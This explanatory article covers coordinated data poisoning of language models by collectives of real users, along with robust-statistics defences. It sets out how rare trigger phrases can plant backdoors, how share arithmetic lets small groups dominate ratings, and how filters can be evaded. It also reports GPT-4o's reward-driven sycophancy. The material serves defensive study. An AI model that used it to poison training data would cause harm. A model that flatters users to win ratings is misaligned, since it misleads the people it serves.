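# Coordinated data poisoning by large numbers of real users: how robust are AI training pipelines?

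## How users' data enter training, and what coordinated distortion is

Data poisoning means deliberately putting false or misleading examples in a machine-learning system's training data. In the textbook case, one attacker works in secret and controls a small part of the data. In coordinated poisoning by real users, many ordinary people with genuine accounts agree to distort what they publish or how they rate a chatbot's answers, often for a political reason. Such a group is called a *collective*. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from both public writing and ratings, so a collective can influence them through either. Researchers disagree about how large a collective must be to have a meaningful effect.

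The idea predates the chatbots. In 2021, MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* described a proposal by Northwestern University researchers, including Nicholas Vincent and Hanlin Li, that the public use its data as a bargaining chip by withholding it, giving it to a competitor, or contributing meaningless or harmful data. The magazine also asked what would happen if millions of people poisoned a company's data together. Vincent cautioned that only the company really knows how well such a campaign worked, and this still applies.

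### From posts and votes to a trained model

Public text enters through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's early guesses are close to random. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word slightly more likely. One person's forum post accounts for a few tiny adjustments among trillions.

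Feedback enters later, in post-training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between two answers, and the developer uses many such choices, called preference data, to train a reward model that predicts how highly people would rate a new answer.

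Most reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include truth or motive, so a dishonest choice affects the scores as much as an honest one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

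Real systems mix these methods, and the mix determines how much influence a user's vote has. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the model behind its user-made AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. The main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators. Users' own behaviour, such as a thumbs-up or a reply within ten minutes, only helped select answers for fine-tuning, because the team found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. That choice also limits how much a coordinated group of users could distort the model. They could still have some influence, since the annotators judged conversations that Meta drew from live traffic.

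User feedback can distort a model even when users don't coordinate. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), another Meta team used feedback more directly. It trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's answers would receive a heart emoji, then optimized the chatbot for hearts alongside helpfulness and safety. At the heaviest weighting, hearts rose by 28% in a live test, but the word "bye" also spread from 0.72% of responses to 2.8%, because people tend to give hearts to friendly farewells. OpenAI had a similar experience in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, also uncoordinated, as a reward signal for GPT-4o. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI attributes this behavior only tentatively to the votes, because it had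 made several changes at once.

The newest variant cuts the time between collecting user data and releasing an updated model to hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model on live use. Software in the editor turns users' reactions into reward signals, and each training cycle draws on billions of tokens (words or parts of words). A new version can ship every five hours if it passes a set of tests. For an earlier model, Cursor needed one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. A distortion could therefore take effect on the day people introduce it, but it would have to influence training despite the very large batch, and the resulting model would have to pass tests for general regressions.

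Developers can also mine the corrections that people type to chatbots. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to sort such remarks from real conversations. The model judged 47.9% of them relevant to every future user with the same question, and much of the rest expressed personal taste. They then planted errors in good answers and had two models revise them, with and without feedback. In the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, a strong AI judge preferred the fixed answer 54.6% of the time when the larger model had revised it and 80.9% when the smaller one had. The feedback in this test was honest, but a judge that so often misses a real correction is a doubtful tool for separating sound feedback from distorted feedback.

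### What developers collect and what they filter

Developers who sell general-purpose models in the European Union now publish summaries of their training data, and the template requires them to disclose whether they trained on data from users' interactions with their services (European Commission, *General FAQ*). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than ten trillion tokens of text from sources including Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the company's own crawler. OpenAI may also use people's interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, reports more than ten trillion tokens and lists preference data, users' feedback and the chats of users who allow it. Google includes chats with its Gemini apps among the data for its Gemma 4 model.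 These disclosures are consistent with an earlier survey, *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, in which King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the policies that six large American developers had in force in May 2025 and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default.

AI companies often train on feedback even when they exclude the user's other chats. A ChatGPT user can opt out of training, but according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation if the user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, when a user who has turned off "Keep Activity" submits feedback, Google may use it together with the last 24 hours of that user's chats. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' data by default, but it makes an exception for feedback that users send. A member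 of a coordinated group therefore supplies the rating and also chooses the question and steers the conversation that goes with it.

The filters that AI companies have described publicly are mostly designed for problems other than coordinated distortion. OpenAI removes spam, hate speech, adult content, duplicates and sites that aggregate personal information. Anthropic's summary mentions filtering, scoring and blocking of illegal content. At Meta, Nie and colleagues screened conversations for privacy and safety, thinned out very similar prompts, and allowed no AI character to supply more than 3% of the sample, but they list no limit per user. Han and colleagues tried a light filter against votes that penalized proper refusals and saw little benefit. They kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on a separate safety reward to offset them. Most of these filters would miss a post that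 a real person writes in fresh words on a lawful subject, though they would be much more likely to catch a single text pasted a million times.

Anthropic removes the link between feedback and the user's identity before using the feedback, according to its article *Is my data used for model training?*, and Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account. This protects users' privacy but makes it harder to check whether one person has voted oddly a thousand times. A developer that wants to check must do so before removing the link, or keep a pseudonym for each user afterward.

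### Many real people and no controller

One person who wants to cast many votes has to create many fake accounts, and platforms have long worked to prevent this. They ask for a phone number or payment card, which makes extra accounts harder to create. They limit how fast an account can act, which slows down scripts. They also look for accounts that share a device or network address, or that were registered in the same hour. Each measure works because one person controls all the accounts.

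These defenses lose most of their effect against a collective of real users. Members pass identity checks because they are real people, and their accounts may have years of ordinary use behind them. Rate limits do not stop someone who rates answers by hand over a normal evening, and the members have different devices and addresses. Banning an organizer does not remove the other members, and banning participants means banning customers, some of whom may have voted sincerely. A developer cannot tell from the thumbs-down votes alone whether a million people dislike an answer or have agreed to pretend they do.

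Despite these advantages, a collective is less precise than a lone attacker, who can tune every example and keep the plan secret. A large group needs instructions simple enough for strangers to follow, and the developer can usually read them too. Some members will follow the instructions badly or stop after a week.

### Degrading, planting and shifting

How to judge success depends on the collective's aim. Some collectives may want to make a model worse at everything, much as AdNauseam, a browser extension, clicks on every advertisement to confuse ad targeting. General degradation requires bad data on a wide range of subjects, including those with plenty of honest data, and developers tend to notice it in their tests before a release. In a simulation by the Northwestern group, reported by MIT Technology Review, a strike by 30% of users could halve the accuracy of a film recommender. But a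 strike withdraws data instead of distorting them, and a recommender depends on its own users' ratings far more than a language model depends on any one group's posts.

Planting a signal means teaching the model to associate a chosen feature, such as a rare phrase, with a chosen output. Honest writers rarely use the phrase, so the model learns almost everything about it from the collective. If the model's behaviour changes only when a trigger appears in the input, the planted signal is a backdoor, and ordinary tests will miss it because they do not contain the trigger.

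A political collective is more likely to want to shift the model's answers on a contested subject, such as a border dispute or the minimum wage. Its contributions compete with a large body of honest writing and with the judgements of raters who disagree. The change is one of degree, such as which side the model presents first or which claims it hedges, and the developer has no set of correct answers to measure it against. Evidence about one aim is a poor guide to another. A handful of documents may be enough to plant a nonsense phrase, but we can infer little from that about how many people it would take to change what a model tells users about taxation.

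### Changing the model or changing the page it looks up

Many chatbots search the web while they answer. Google notes, for example, that some Gemini responses draw on Search results. If a group rewrites a page that the chatbot then retrieves, the answer may change within minutes. The model's parameters don't change, so the effect is limited to questions that lead to that page and ends once someone corrects the page.

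Poisoning the training data works more slowly and lasts longer. OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra ran until about May 2026, and the model went on sale in Europe on 3 September, so a page had to be online months before the release to be included. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* points out that a model no longer has access to the original data after training. Correcting the page at that point therefore does not change the model. Asking the same question with web search switched off is a rough way to tell whether training or a retrieved page distorted an answer, because an answer that stays distorted cannot come from a page the chatbot has just retrieved. The same page can distort answers in both ways if a crawler collects it for the next model.

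### Share of people and share of data

The *coordinated share*, c, is the fraction of the training data that the collective controls. For ratings, this can differ greatly from the collective's share of users, because most users hardly ever rate anything. Suppose 10,000 users each see 100 answers. One per cent of them, 100 people, join a collective and rate every answer they see, which makes 10,000 ratings. The other 9,900 users each rate one answer in a hundred, which makes 9,900 ratings. The collective then controls 10,000 of the 19,900 ratings, or just over half.

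In general, if a fraction p of users belongs to the collective and rates a fraction a of the answers it sees, while everyone else rates a fraction b, then

c = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

With p at 1% and members who rate everything, the result depends entirely on how active the others are:

| Other users rate | Coordinated share of ratings |
|---|---|
| every answer | 1% |
| 1 answer in 10 | 9% |
| 1 answer in 100 | 50% |
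| 1 answer in 1,000 | 91% |

The last row is close to a real case. Han and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart. Members who gave hearts to every answer would teach the reward model little about which answers to favour. But if members made up 1% of users and gave hearts only to the half of the answers that suited them, they would still supply 83% of all hearts. The team sampled its data so that hearts made up a tenth of one million training examples. Under the same assumptions, the collective would provide about 8% of the whole set, including 83% of the examples that teach the reward model what people love.

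Capping the number of ratings counted per person undoes most of this effect. If the developer counts one rating from each user in the example of 10,000, the collective's share falls back to 1%. But the developer then also discards most of the ratings from its most active honest users, and it has to know which ratings came from the same person. Using paid annotators avoids the problem because the company decides who rates and how much.

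If a million people each published 10,000 tokens of public text, roughly 7,500 English words, they would add ten billion tokens, at most 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus. Their share of the text on a narrow subject could be much larger. If they all wrote about a local dispute, and everything else written about it came to one billion tokens, they would have produced about 91% of the text on that dispute.

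## The view that harm is limited by the share of bad data: contamination bounds

Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly wrong data, offers the most reassuring answer to coordinated distortion. When a collective controls a small share c of the data, a well-designed method can keep the error small no matter what the collective does with that share. This is mathematically proven, so it holds even for strategies nobody has thought of yet. However, some error provably remains no matter how much data a developer collects.

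### Two models of bad data

The statistician Peter Huber introduced the standard model in 1964. It treats the observed data as a mixture

(1 − c)P + cQ,

in which P is the distribution of honest contributions and Q is whatever the collective chooses. The developer sees only the mixture and wants to learn something about P, such as its mean. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, judge a method by its error under the worst possible P and Q, so a method earns no credit for working well against a clumsy collective.

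In Huber's model, the collective can only add data, and it chooses Q without seeing individual honest contributions. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, focus on a stronger version called strong contamination, in which an adversary inspects the whole honest sample and replaces up to a fraction c of it with any data it chooses.

A collective can do more harm if it can delete honest votes as well as add its own. Suppose 60% of honest people approve of an answer, and a collective supplies 10 of 100 votes. If the other 90 votes split 54 to 36, the collective can lower approval to 54% by voting against the answer. If it can instead start with 100 honest votes and replace ten approving ones with disapproving ones, approval falls to 50%.

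Huber's model fits a collective of newcomers who would otherwise have contributed nothing. The strong contamination model also covers members who would have voted sincerely, and whose real opinions disappear from the data when they join the collective. This second model gives a collective more power than most would have, because users can't read each other's votes. A guarantee that holds under it is therefore somewhat conservative.

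### What no amount of data can reveal

Suppose the honest distribution could be either P1 or P2, and the collective has a response to each, Q1 or Q2, that makes the observed data look the same:

(1 − c)P1 + cQ1 = (1 − c)P2 + cQ2.

The developer then can't learn which of the two is true, even from an infinite sample. Rearranging gives

c(Q1 − Q2) = (1 − c)(P2 − P1).

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, so it can't exceed 1. The left side is therefore at most c for any event, and the disguise works only if the total variation distance between P1 and P2 is at most c/(1 − c).

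The collective can make any two distributions that close produce the same observed data. If the true distribution is P1, it adds enough of the outcomes that are rarer under P1 than under P2 to make up the difference. If the true distribution is P2, it does the reverse. It uses any remaining capacity identically in both cases.

Suppose a collective casts 10% of the votes on an answer, and 55% of all votes approve. If every member approved, honest voters supplied the other 45 points out of their 90, so honest approval is 50%. If every member disapproved, honest voters supplied all 55 points, so honest approval is 61%. Any value in between is also possible. The width of this interval, about 11 percentage points, is c/(1 − c) with c = 0.1. If observed approval were 52%, honest approval could be anywhere from 47% to 58%, so the developer couldn't tell whether most honest voters approve.

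| Coordinated share | Possible honest approval when 55% of all votes approve | Observed approval that proves an honest majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54.5% to 55.6% | above 50.5% |
| 5% | 52.6% to 57.9% | above 52.5% |
| 10% | 50.0% to 61.1% | above 55% |
| 20% | 43.8% to 68.8% | above 60% |
| 30% | 35.7% to 78.6% | above 65% |

These intervals apply to a perfect count of unlimited votes. Real samples add sampling error, about 5 percentage points for 100 votes and 0.05 for a million. Chen and colleagues prove a general lower bound that combines both sources of error. The best achievable error is at least on the order of the error from limited clean data or the gap between honest distributions that the collective can make indistinguishable, whichever is larger.

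In simple problems such as estimating a single average, bad data become the main source of error once they number more than about the square root of the sample size. That is roughly 100 bad points in 10,000 (1%), or 1,000 in a million (0.1%). A larger dataset therefore makes a developer's estimates more precise, but it also lowers the share of the data that a collective must supply to become the main source of error.

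### Why the mean fails and the median holds

The breakdown point of a method is the smallest share of bad data that can push its estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean, it is practically zero. If nine people estimate that a repair will cost $100 and a tenth enters $1 million, the mean jumps to about $100,000. The median stays at $100 because it depends only on the order of the values. As long as honest values are in the majority, the median must fall within their range, so its breakdown point is one half.

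Without outside information, no method can tolerate half or more of the data being bad. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains this by symmetry. If half the data are fake, the fake half can be a copy of the real half shifted by any distance, and nothing in the data shows which half is real. The formula above gives the same limit, because at c = 0.5, c/(1 − c) equals 1 and every possible honest distribution fits what the developer sees. Learning from a dishonest majority requires outside information, such as a small set of trusted data.

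Bad data can still do a lot of damage below the breakdown point. Suppose honest values follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and the collective puts all its values far out on one side. The median then moves by 0.14 standard deviations at c = 10%, by 0.32 at 20% and by 0.97 at 40%. No other method of estimating the centre has a smaller worst-case error. At c = 10%, for example, the collective can make two bell curves indistinguishable if their centres are up to 0.28 standard deviations apart. At that distance, even a guess halfway between the centres is off by 0.14.

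When the coordinated share c is small, the unavoidable error with Gaussian data is roughly proportional to c. The error is larger, of order √c, if the developer knows only that the variance of the honest data is bounded, because honest data may then contain rare extreme values. For example, 1% of honest values could lie ten standard deviations from the centre. They would add only 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the variance but move the mean by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. A collective with 1% of the data can imitate these values, so the developer can't rule out an error of about 0.1, compared with 0.013 for Gaussian data.

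The breakdown point matters less for thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each vote can take only two values, so even a plain average limits its effect. The interval in the table shows how much influence the collective can have on that average.

### Finding a conspiracy in many dimensions

Language models represent text as long lists of numbers, and robust estimation is much harder in many dimensions than in one. If honest data has 10,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, a typical honest point lies about 100 units from the centre, because small deviations in many directions add up. A collective with 1% of the data can place all its points at that distance in the same direction. Measuring each point's distance from the centre would not reveal them, but together they would shift the mean by 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit.

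Taking the median of each coordinate separately can still give an error of order c√d in d dimensions, which here is again about 1 unit, while the best possible method has an error of order 0.01. John Tukey's multidimensional median, which takes every direction into account, achieves order c under Huber's model. But Diakonikolas and Kane note that computing it is intractable in general, and Chen and colleagues put its highest breakdown point at one third. Until 2016, every known method that ran in reasonable time could tolerate only a negligible share of bad data in high dimensions.

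Spectral filtering is one of the techniques that changed this. The algorithm first finds the direction in which the data vary most. In the example, the variance of the honest data is 1 in every direction, but the collective's points add about 0.01 × 100² = 100 to the variance in their direction. The algorithm then removes the points that are most extreme along that direction, or reduces their weight, and repeats the process. It stops when no direction has an abnormally large variance and returns the mean of the remaining data as its estimate.

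The filter doesn't need to catch every bad point to work. To move the mean by δ, a share c of the points must lie δ/c from the centre on average, which adds at least δ²/c to the variance. With c = 1%, a shift of 0.5 adds 25 to a normal variance of 1, which is easy to detect. A shift of 0.02 adds only 0.04, which the filter may miss, but a shift that small does little harm. The filter also removes some good points, but on balance it removes more bad ones. With bounded variance, it reaches the best possible error, of order √c. For Gaussian data it comes close, with error of order c√log(1/c), which at c = 1% is about twice the ideal. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) describes a version that runs in nearly linear time, even against strong contamination.

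Independent mistakes scatter in many directions and mostly cancel. The strongest point in favour of the optimistic view is that a campaign can move the average only if its members push the same way, which makes them visible. But filtering them out requires knowing how widely honest data spread. When a question divides people into two sincere camps, the data may vary most along the political divide, and a filter designed for a single bell curve could delete much of the smaller camp's data.

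### Judging users by their whole history

So far each rating has stood alone. A developer who knows which ratings came from the same person can do better. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant (2018), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, study data from many sources that each supply k samples. A share c of the sources may send anything. The honest ones each draw from a distribution within total variation distance η of a common one, which the developer wants to learn. The best achievable error is of order

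η + c/√k.

The second term shrinks as k grows because dishonest ratings are easier to detect in a longer record. If honest users approve of 55% of answers, an honest user who rates 100 of them will approve of about 55, give or take 5. A member who rejects all 100 stands out. To blend in, the member has to approve of around 50, which shifts the average much less than rejecting them all would. With c = 10% and η = 0, the error is of order 0.1 at one rating per user, 0.01 at 100 ratings and 0.001 at 10,000.

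Treating each user as one batch also removes the advantage of members who submit unusually many ratings, much as a cap on ratings per person does. But it requires developers to keep each person's ratings linked over time, and some remove that link for privacy.

Political disagreement mainly affects the first term. Suppose one camp approves of an answer's slant 80% of the time, the other 20%, and the average over both is 50%. Each honest user is then 0.3 away from the average. A longer rating history shows more precisely which camp a user belongs to, but doesn't bring that user closer to the average. Even at η = 0.05, the sum of the two terms falls from 0.15 with one rating per user to 0.06 with 100, and further ratings barely reduce it.

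A developer might settle for estimating the average opinion of honest users, so that their differences offset one another. Members of the collective can still pass as honest users. In the extreme case, every honest user either always approves or always rejects. A thousand ratings from one person then carry no more information than the first, and a member of the collective looks exactly like an honest user. The uncertainty is again c/(1 − c), as it is with a single vote.

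### Bounds for learning from preferences

Comparisons between answers are harder to analyse than votes, because the developer uses them to estimate a reward and then trains a model to maximize it. Most proofs simplify the problem by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features of each answer. With the Bradley–Terry formula, this assumption turns reward modelling into logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The proofs then give an upper bound on how much less true reward the trained model gets than a good alternative.

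Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) gave the first guarantees of this kind in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They call their assumption Huber contamination, but they let the attacker inspect the dataset and alter both answers and labels, as in strong contamination. Their procedure estimates the weights, keeps the fraction 1 − c of comparisons that best fit them, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Where the data leave the weights uncertain, it trains the model to do well under the least favourable plausible weights.

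*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) obtains sharper bounds for both RLHF and DPO when an adversary changes only the labels. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several interacting agents with separate preferences. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) analyses a system that learns continuously, one comparison per round, while an adversary flips at most C labels.

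| Analysis | What the adversary may change | Loss that more data cannot remove |
|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | answers and labels | nearly c with uniform coverage; √c or the fourth root of c under weaker conditions |
| Zhou and colleagues | labels | c with uniform coverage; √c otherwise |
| Nika and colleagues | answers and labels | nearly c with uniform coverage; √c otherwise |
| Ni and Lai | C labels in K rounds | C in total, so C/K per round |

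When the share of bad data, c, is 1%, a loss of order c is about 0.01, one of order √c is about 0.1, and one of order the fourth root of c is about 0.3. Which order applies depends on coverage, or how well the comparisons in the dataset span the features that matter. Even under uniform coverage, where the data are informative in every direction, the bound divides c by a measure of how well the data cover the least-covered direction. If 1% of comparisons concern a border dispute, for example, a collective that contributes 0.5% of all comparisons, all on that dispute, supplies half the data on it.

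Zhou and colleagues show that the bounds also contain a constant that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. They attribute its absence from Mandal and colleagues' original result to an error in the proof. The constant grows this way because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, a few contrary votes distort the estimate most where honest people almost all agree. If two answers are equally good, changing 1% of the votes moves the estimated difference in their scores by 0.04 points. If one answer leads by 5 points, honest people prefer it 99.3% of the time, and changing 1% of the votes lowers that to 98.3%, which corresponds to a lead of only 4.1 points.

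For systems that must avoid rare bad outcomes, Ni and Lai propose a method that maximizes the average result in the worst cases. When it targets the worst 1% of cases, the bound on ordinary statistical error is 10 times as large as when it targets the overall average, but the penalty for corrupted labels is 100 times as large.

Other results point the opposite way. In the models they study, a collective needs a minimum share of bad data to succeed. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that in a simplified form of DPO, each flipped label changes the slope of the training loss by a limited amount. To make training settle on a chosen target, the flips must cancel the slope that honest data create there. That slope is a sum over all the comparisons, so for a fixed target, both the slope and the required number of flips grow roughly in proportion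 to the dataset. The paper also cites an earlier proof that attackers who add new comparisons need a number proportional to the size of the original dataset.

### Random flips are a much easier problem

Many methods with "robust" in their name protect against random error, and their guarantees don't hold against a collective. The clearest example is robust DPO, which assumes that labels flip at random with a known probability f (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024, *Provably Robust DPO*). It multiplies the loss for the recorded preference by 1 − f, subtracts f times the loss for the reversed preference, and divides the result by 1 − 2f. On average, this equals the loss that clean labels would have given. The remaining error is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2f), for d features and n comparisons, and it shrinks to zero as n grows.

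In the same vote, if 10% of votes flip at random and 55% of the recorded votes approve, true approval must be 56.25%, because 0.9 × 56.25 + 0.1 × 43.75 = 55. If a collective instead casts 10% of the votes however it likes, the developer knows only that approval among honest voters lies between 50% and 61%. Zhou and colleagues call random flipping a much weaker model, and their bound for robust DPO contains an error term that doesn't vanish once an adversary picks the labels.

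They also found that correcting for random flips can help an adversary. In some privacy schemes, each user's device flips votes at random before sending them, and the developer then scales up the results to undo the noise. If 27% of votes flip, the scaling factor is about 2.2. If members can alter their votes after the device has added its noise, the scaling magnifies those altered votes too, and the bound on the damage they do rises by the same factor.

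Other methods relax the assumption of uniform random error but don't cover the worst case. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin et al., 2024) gives every comparison its own correction term and assumes that only a small fraction of comparisons need one. This allows for intentional distortion, but if the collective supplies most of the comparisons on a narrow subject, the honest ones could look like the ones that need correction. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison from the length of the answers, how predictable the text is, and how strongly the model prefers one answer. None of these factors directly records the subject, which a political collective would use to choose which comparisons to flip.

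Experiments can have the same gap. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) reports that robust variants of DPO held up better than ordinary ones when 25% of labels were wrong. But the researchers chose which labels to corrupt at random, whereas a collective would choose them deliberately.

### Where language-model training departs from the assumptions

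In theory, the share of bad data limits harm even in ordinary training. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) notes that the mixture (1 − c)P + cQ always lies within total variation distance c of P. An idealized language model that matched its training text perfectly would reproduce the mixture, so the probability of any answer would differ by at most c from its probability under honest text. But the relevant c is the bad share of the text that bears on the particular question. In the earlier example, a million people wrote 91% of the text on a local dispute, so they could change the probability of an answer about it by up to 91 percentage points.

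The guarantees for preference learning have a similar gap, because they limit only the average loss of reward across all prompts. An average loss of 1% could mean complete failure on 1% of prompts. The average is the right measure for a collective that wants to degrade the model everywhere, but a poor one for a backdoor or a campaign about a single election.

Robust methods also need information that developers rarely have. The trimming procedure takes c as an input, and a developer who sets it at 1% when the collective controls 5% of the data will leave distorted comparisons in. One who sets it at 20% to be safe will discard the comparisons that fit the general pattern worst, which may include sincere minority opinions. The theory also assumes that all honest data come from one well-behaved distribution P, but web text mixes languages, genres, decades and political camps. It isn't obvious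 what P would be for a question such as the right level of the minimum wage.

The largest gap between these proofs and real training is the model they assume. Nearly all of them rely on fixed features and linear rewards, while a neural network learns its own features from the data, including the bad data, and can memorize rare patterns without changing much else. In pretraining experiments, the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that only the share of bad data matters. Nika and colleagues kept to linear rewards partly because they knew of no corruption-robust version of the standard estimation method for more general models. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations, in a large grid world, and left fine-tuning large language models to future work.

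## The view that small coordinated groups suffice: collective action on learning algorithms

The contamination bounds limit average error, but a collective that wants to change a model's response to one phrase or subject only has to outweigh the honest data on that target. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) formalized this idea in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* and concluded that very small collectives can have significant control over a learning algorithm.

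The paper was written with gig workers in mind. Freelancers, for example, might agree to put the same inconspicuous mark in their résumés so that a platform's algorithm learns to associate it with a sought-after skill. The paper calls its approach "decidedly not adversarial" but acknowledges that the techniques are close to data poisoning.

In the basic model, a firm trains a classifier, a model that assigns a label to each input, on the mixture (1 − c)P + cQ from the contamination model. Each person contributes one data point, so the collective's share of people equals its share of data. The firm treats all of its data as genuine, and the aim is to work out what a simple strategy can achieve against it. Robust statistics, by contrast, looks for the best defence against the worst attack.

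### Outweighing the honest data on one signal

The collective picks a signal, such as a rare phrase, and a target label. Each member adds the signal to their data point and gives it the target label. Success, S, is the share of ordinary inputs that the trained classifier would give the target label if someone added the signal to them. Two properties of the honest data determine how hard this is:

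- **Signal rarity (ξ)** is the share of honest data that already contain the signal. A smaller ξ means a rarer signal.
- **The label gap (Δ)** is how far the target label trails the most common label among honest data with the signal. If honest texts on a subject split 55 to 45 against the collective's side, Δ is 0.1. If they all give the same other label, Δ is 1.

Suppose first that the classifier can't tell inputs with the signal apart. Honest data give the leading label an advantage of (1 − c)Δξ, measured as a share of all the data, and the collective adds c to the target label. The collective therefore wins if

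c > (1 − c)Δξ.

Real inputs differ, and the collective's data may be thin where honest data are plentiful. For each input with the signal, we can divide the honest advantage by the collective's contribution. The collective can lose only where this ratio is 1 or more. Averaged over the collective's data, the ratio is at most ((1 − c)/c)Δξ. A quantity that is never negative can't reach 1 more often than its average, so

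S ≥ 1 − ((1 − c)/c) · Δ · ξ.

Solving for c gives an upper limit on the critical mass, the smallest coordinated share that reaches success S:

c* ≤ Δξ / (1 − S + Δξ).

For 90% success, this means that the collective's data must outnumber the honest data with the signal by 10Δ to 1.

| Target | ξ | Δ | Share that guarantees 90% success | Share that suffices if all inputs with the signal look alike |
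|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare phrase | 0.001 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| A common subject on which honest writers agree | 0.2 | 1 | 67% | 17% |
| The same subject, with opinion split 55 to 45 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 17% | 2% |

The guaranteed shares are sufficient, but Hardt and colleagues don't show that they are necessary. The last column comes from the simpler winning condition and shows how much smaller a successful collective can be. In both columns, rarity and disagreement among honest people help the collective.

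These shares translate into very different numbers of people. Suppose each member writes 10,000 tokens for a ten-trillion-token corpus. If documents with an invented phrase make up one ten-millionth of the honest text, the share required by the formula is about a millionth of the corpus, which 1,000 members could write. Reversing the 55–45 split on a subject that fills a fifth of the corpus would take at least 2% of the corpus, or 20 million members.

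These numbers are only a rough guide for language models, which aren't classifiers. Chatbots usually choose words at random according to the model's probabilities, so their answers shift gradually instead of flipping at a threshold. On the evenly split subject, a model that reproduced its training text exactly would take the collective's side 45% of the time without a collective, 50% if the collective supplied 2% of the data, and about 72% if it supplied 17%. Like the contamination bounds, the theory is based only on shares of the data, so it doesn't explain the pretraining results on backdoors.

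Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, restate the result for the least favourable gap, Δ = 1. They also caution that the theorem covers the classifier's predictions but not what members gain from them, such as higher pay.

### When the classifier is imperfect

So far the classifier has always picked the most common label. Hardt and colleagues also allow for an imperfect one, whose choices would be optimal for some distribution within total variation distance t of the training data. They subtract a further term from the guarantee:

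S ≥ 1 − ((1 − c)/c) · Δ · ξ − t/(1 − t).

The limit on the critical mass becomes

c* ≤ Δξ / (1 − S − t/(1 − t) + Δξ).

At t = 0.05, the share needed for the rare phrase doubles from 1% to about 2%. Once t reaches 1/11, the formula no longer guarantees 90% success, however large the group is.

This correction is too small for rare signals. If c is 1% and ξ is 0.001, only about 1.1% of the training data contain the phrase. A classifier could get all of these inputs wrong and still have a t of only 0.011. The collective would then fail completely, although the formula gives a success rate of at least 89%. A small collective can therefore count on success only if the model learns rare patterns as well as common ones, rather than just performing well on average.

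### Changing features without changing labels

A person who writes a public post controls both the signal and the words that follow it. A freelancer has less control, because they can edit a résumé but may not be able to choose the skills the platform records for it. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers is in between, because they choose the prompt and the vote but the model writes the answers.

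For people who can't change labels, Hardt and colleagues propose a weaker strategy. Members whose data already have the target label add the signal, and the others change nothing. Let p be the lowest probability of the target label for any kind of input in the honest data. Then

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(pc)) · ξ.

For the rare phrase, 90% success requires a collective of 1% if p is 0.5, 9% if p is 0.1, and 99% if p is 0.01. The strategy works well only if the target label is plausible for every kind of input. When some inputs almost never have that label, the rest of the text can override the signal.

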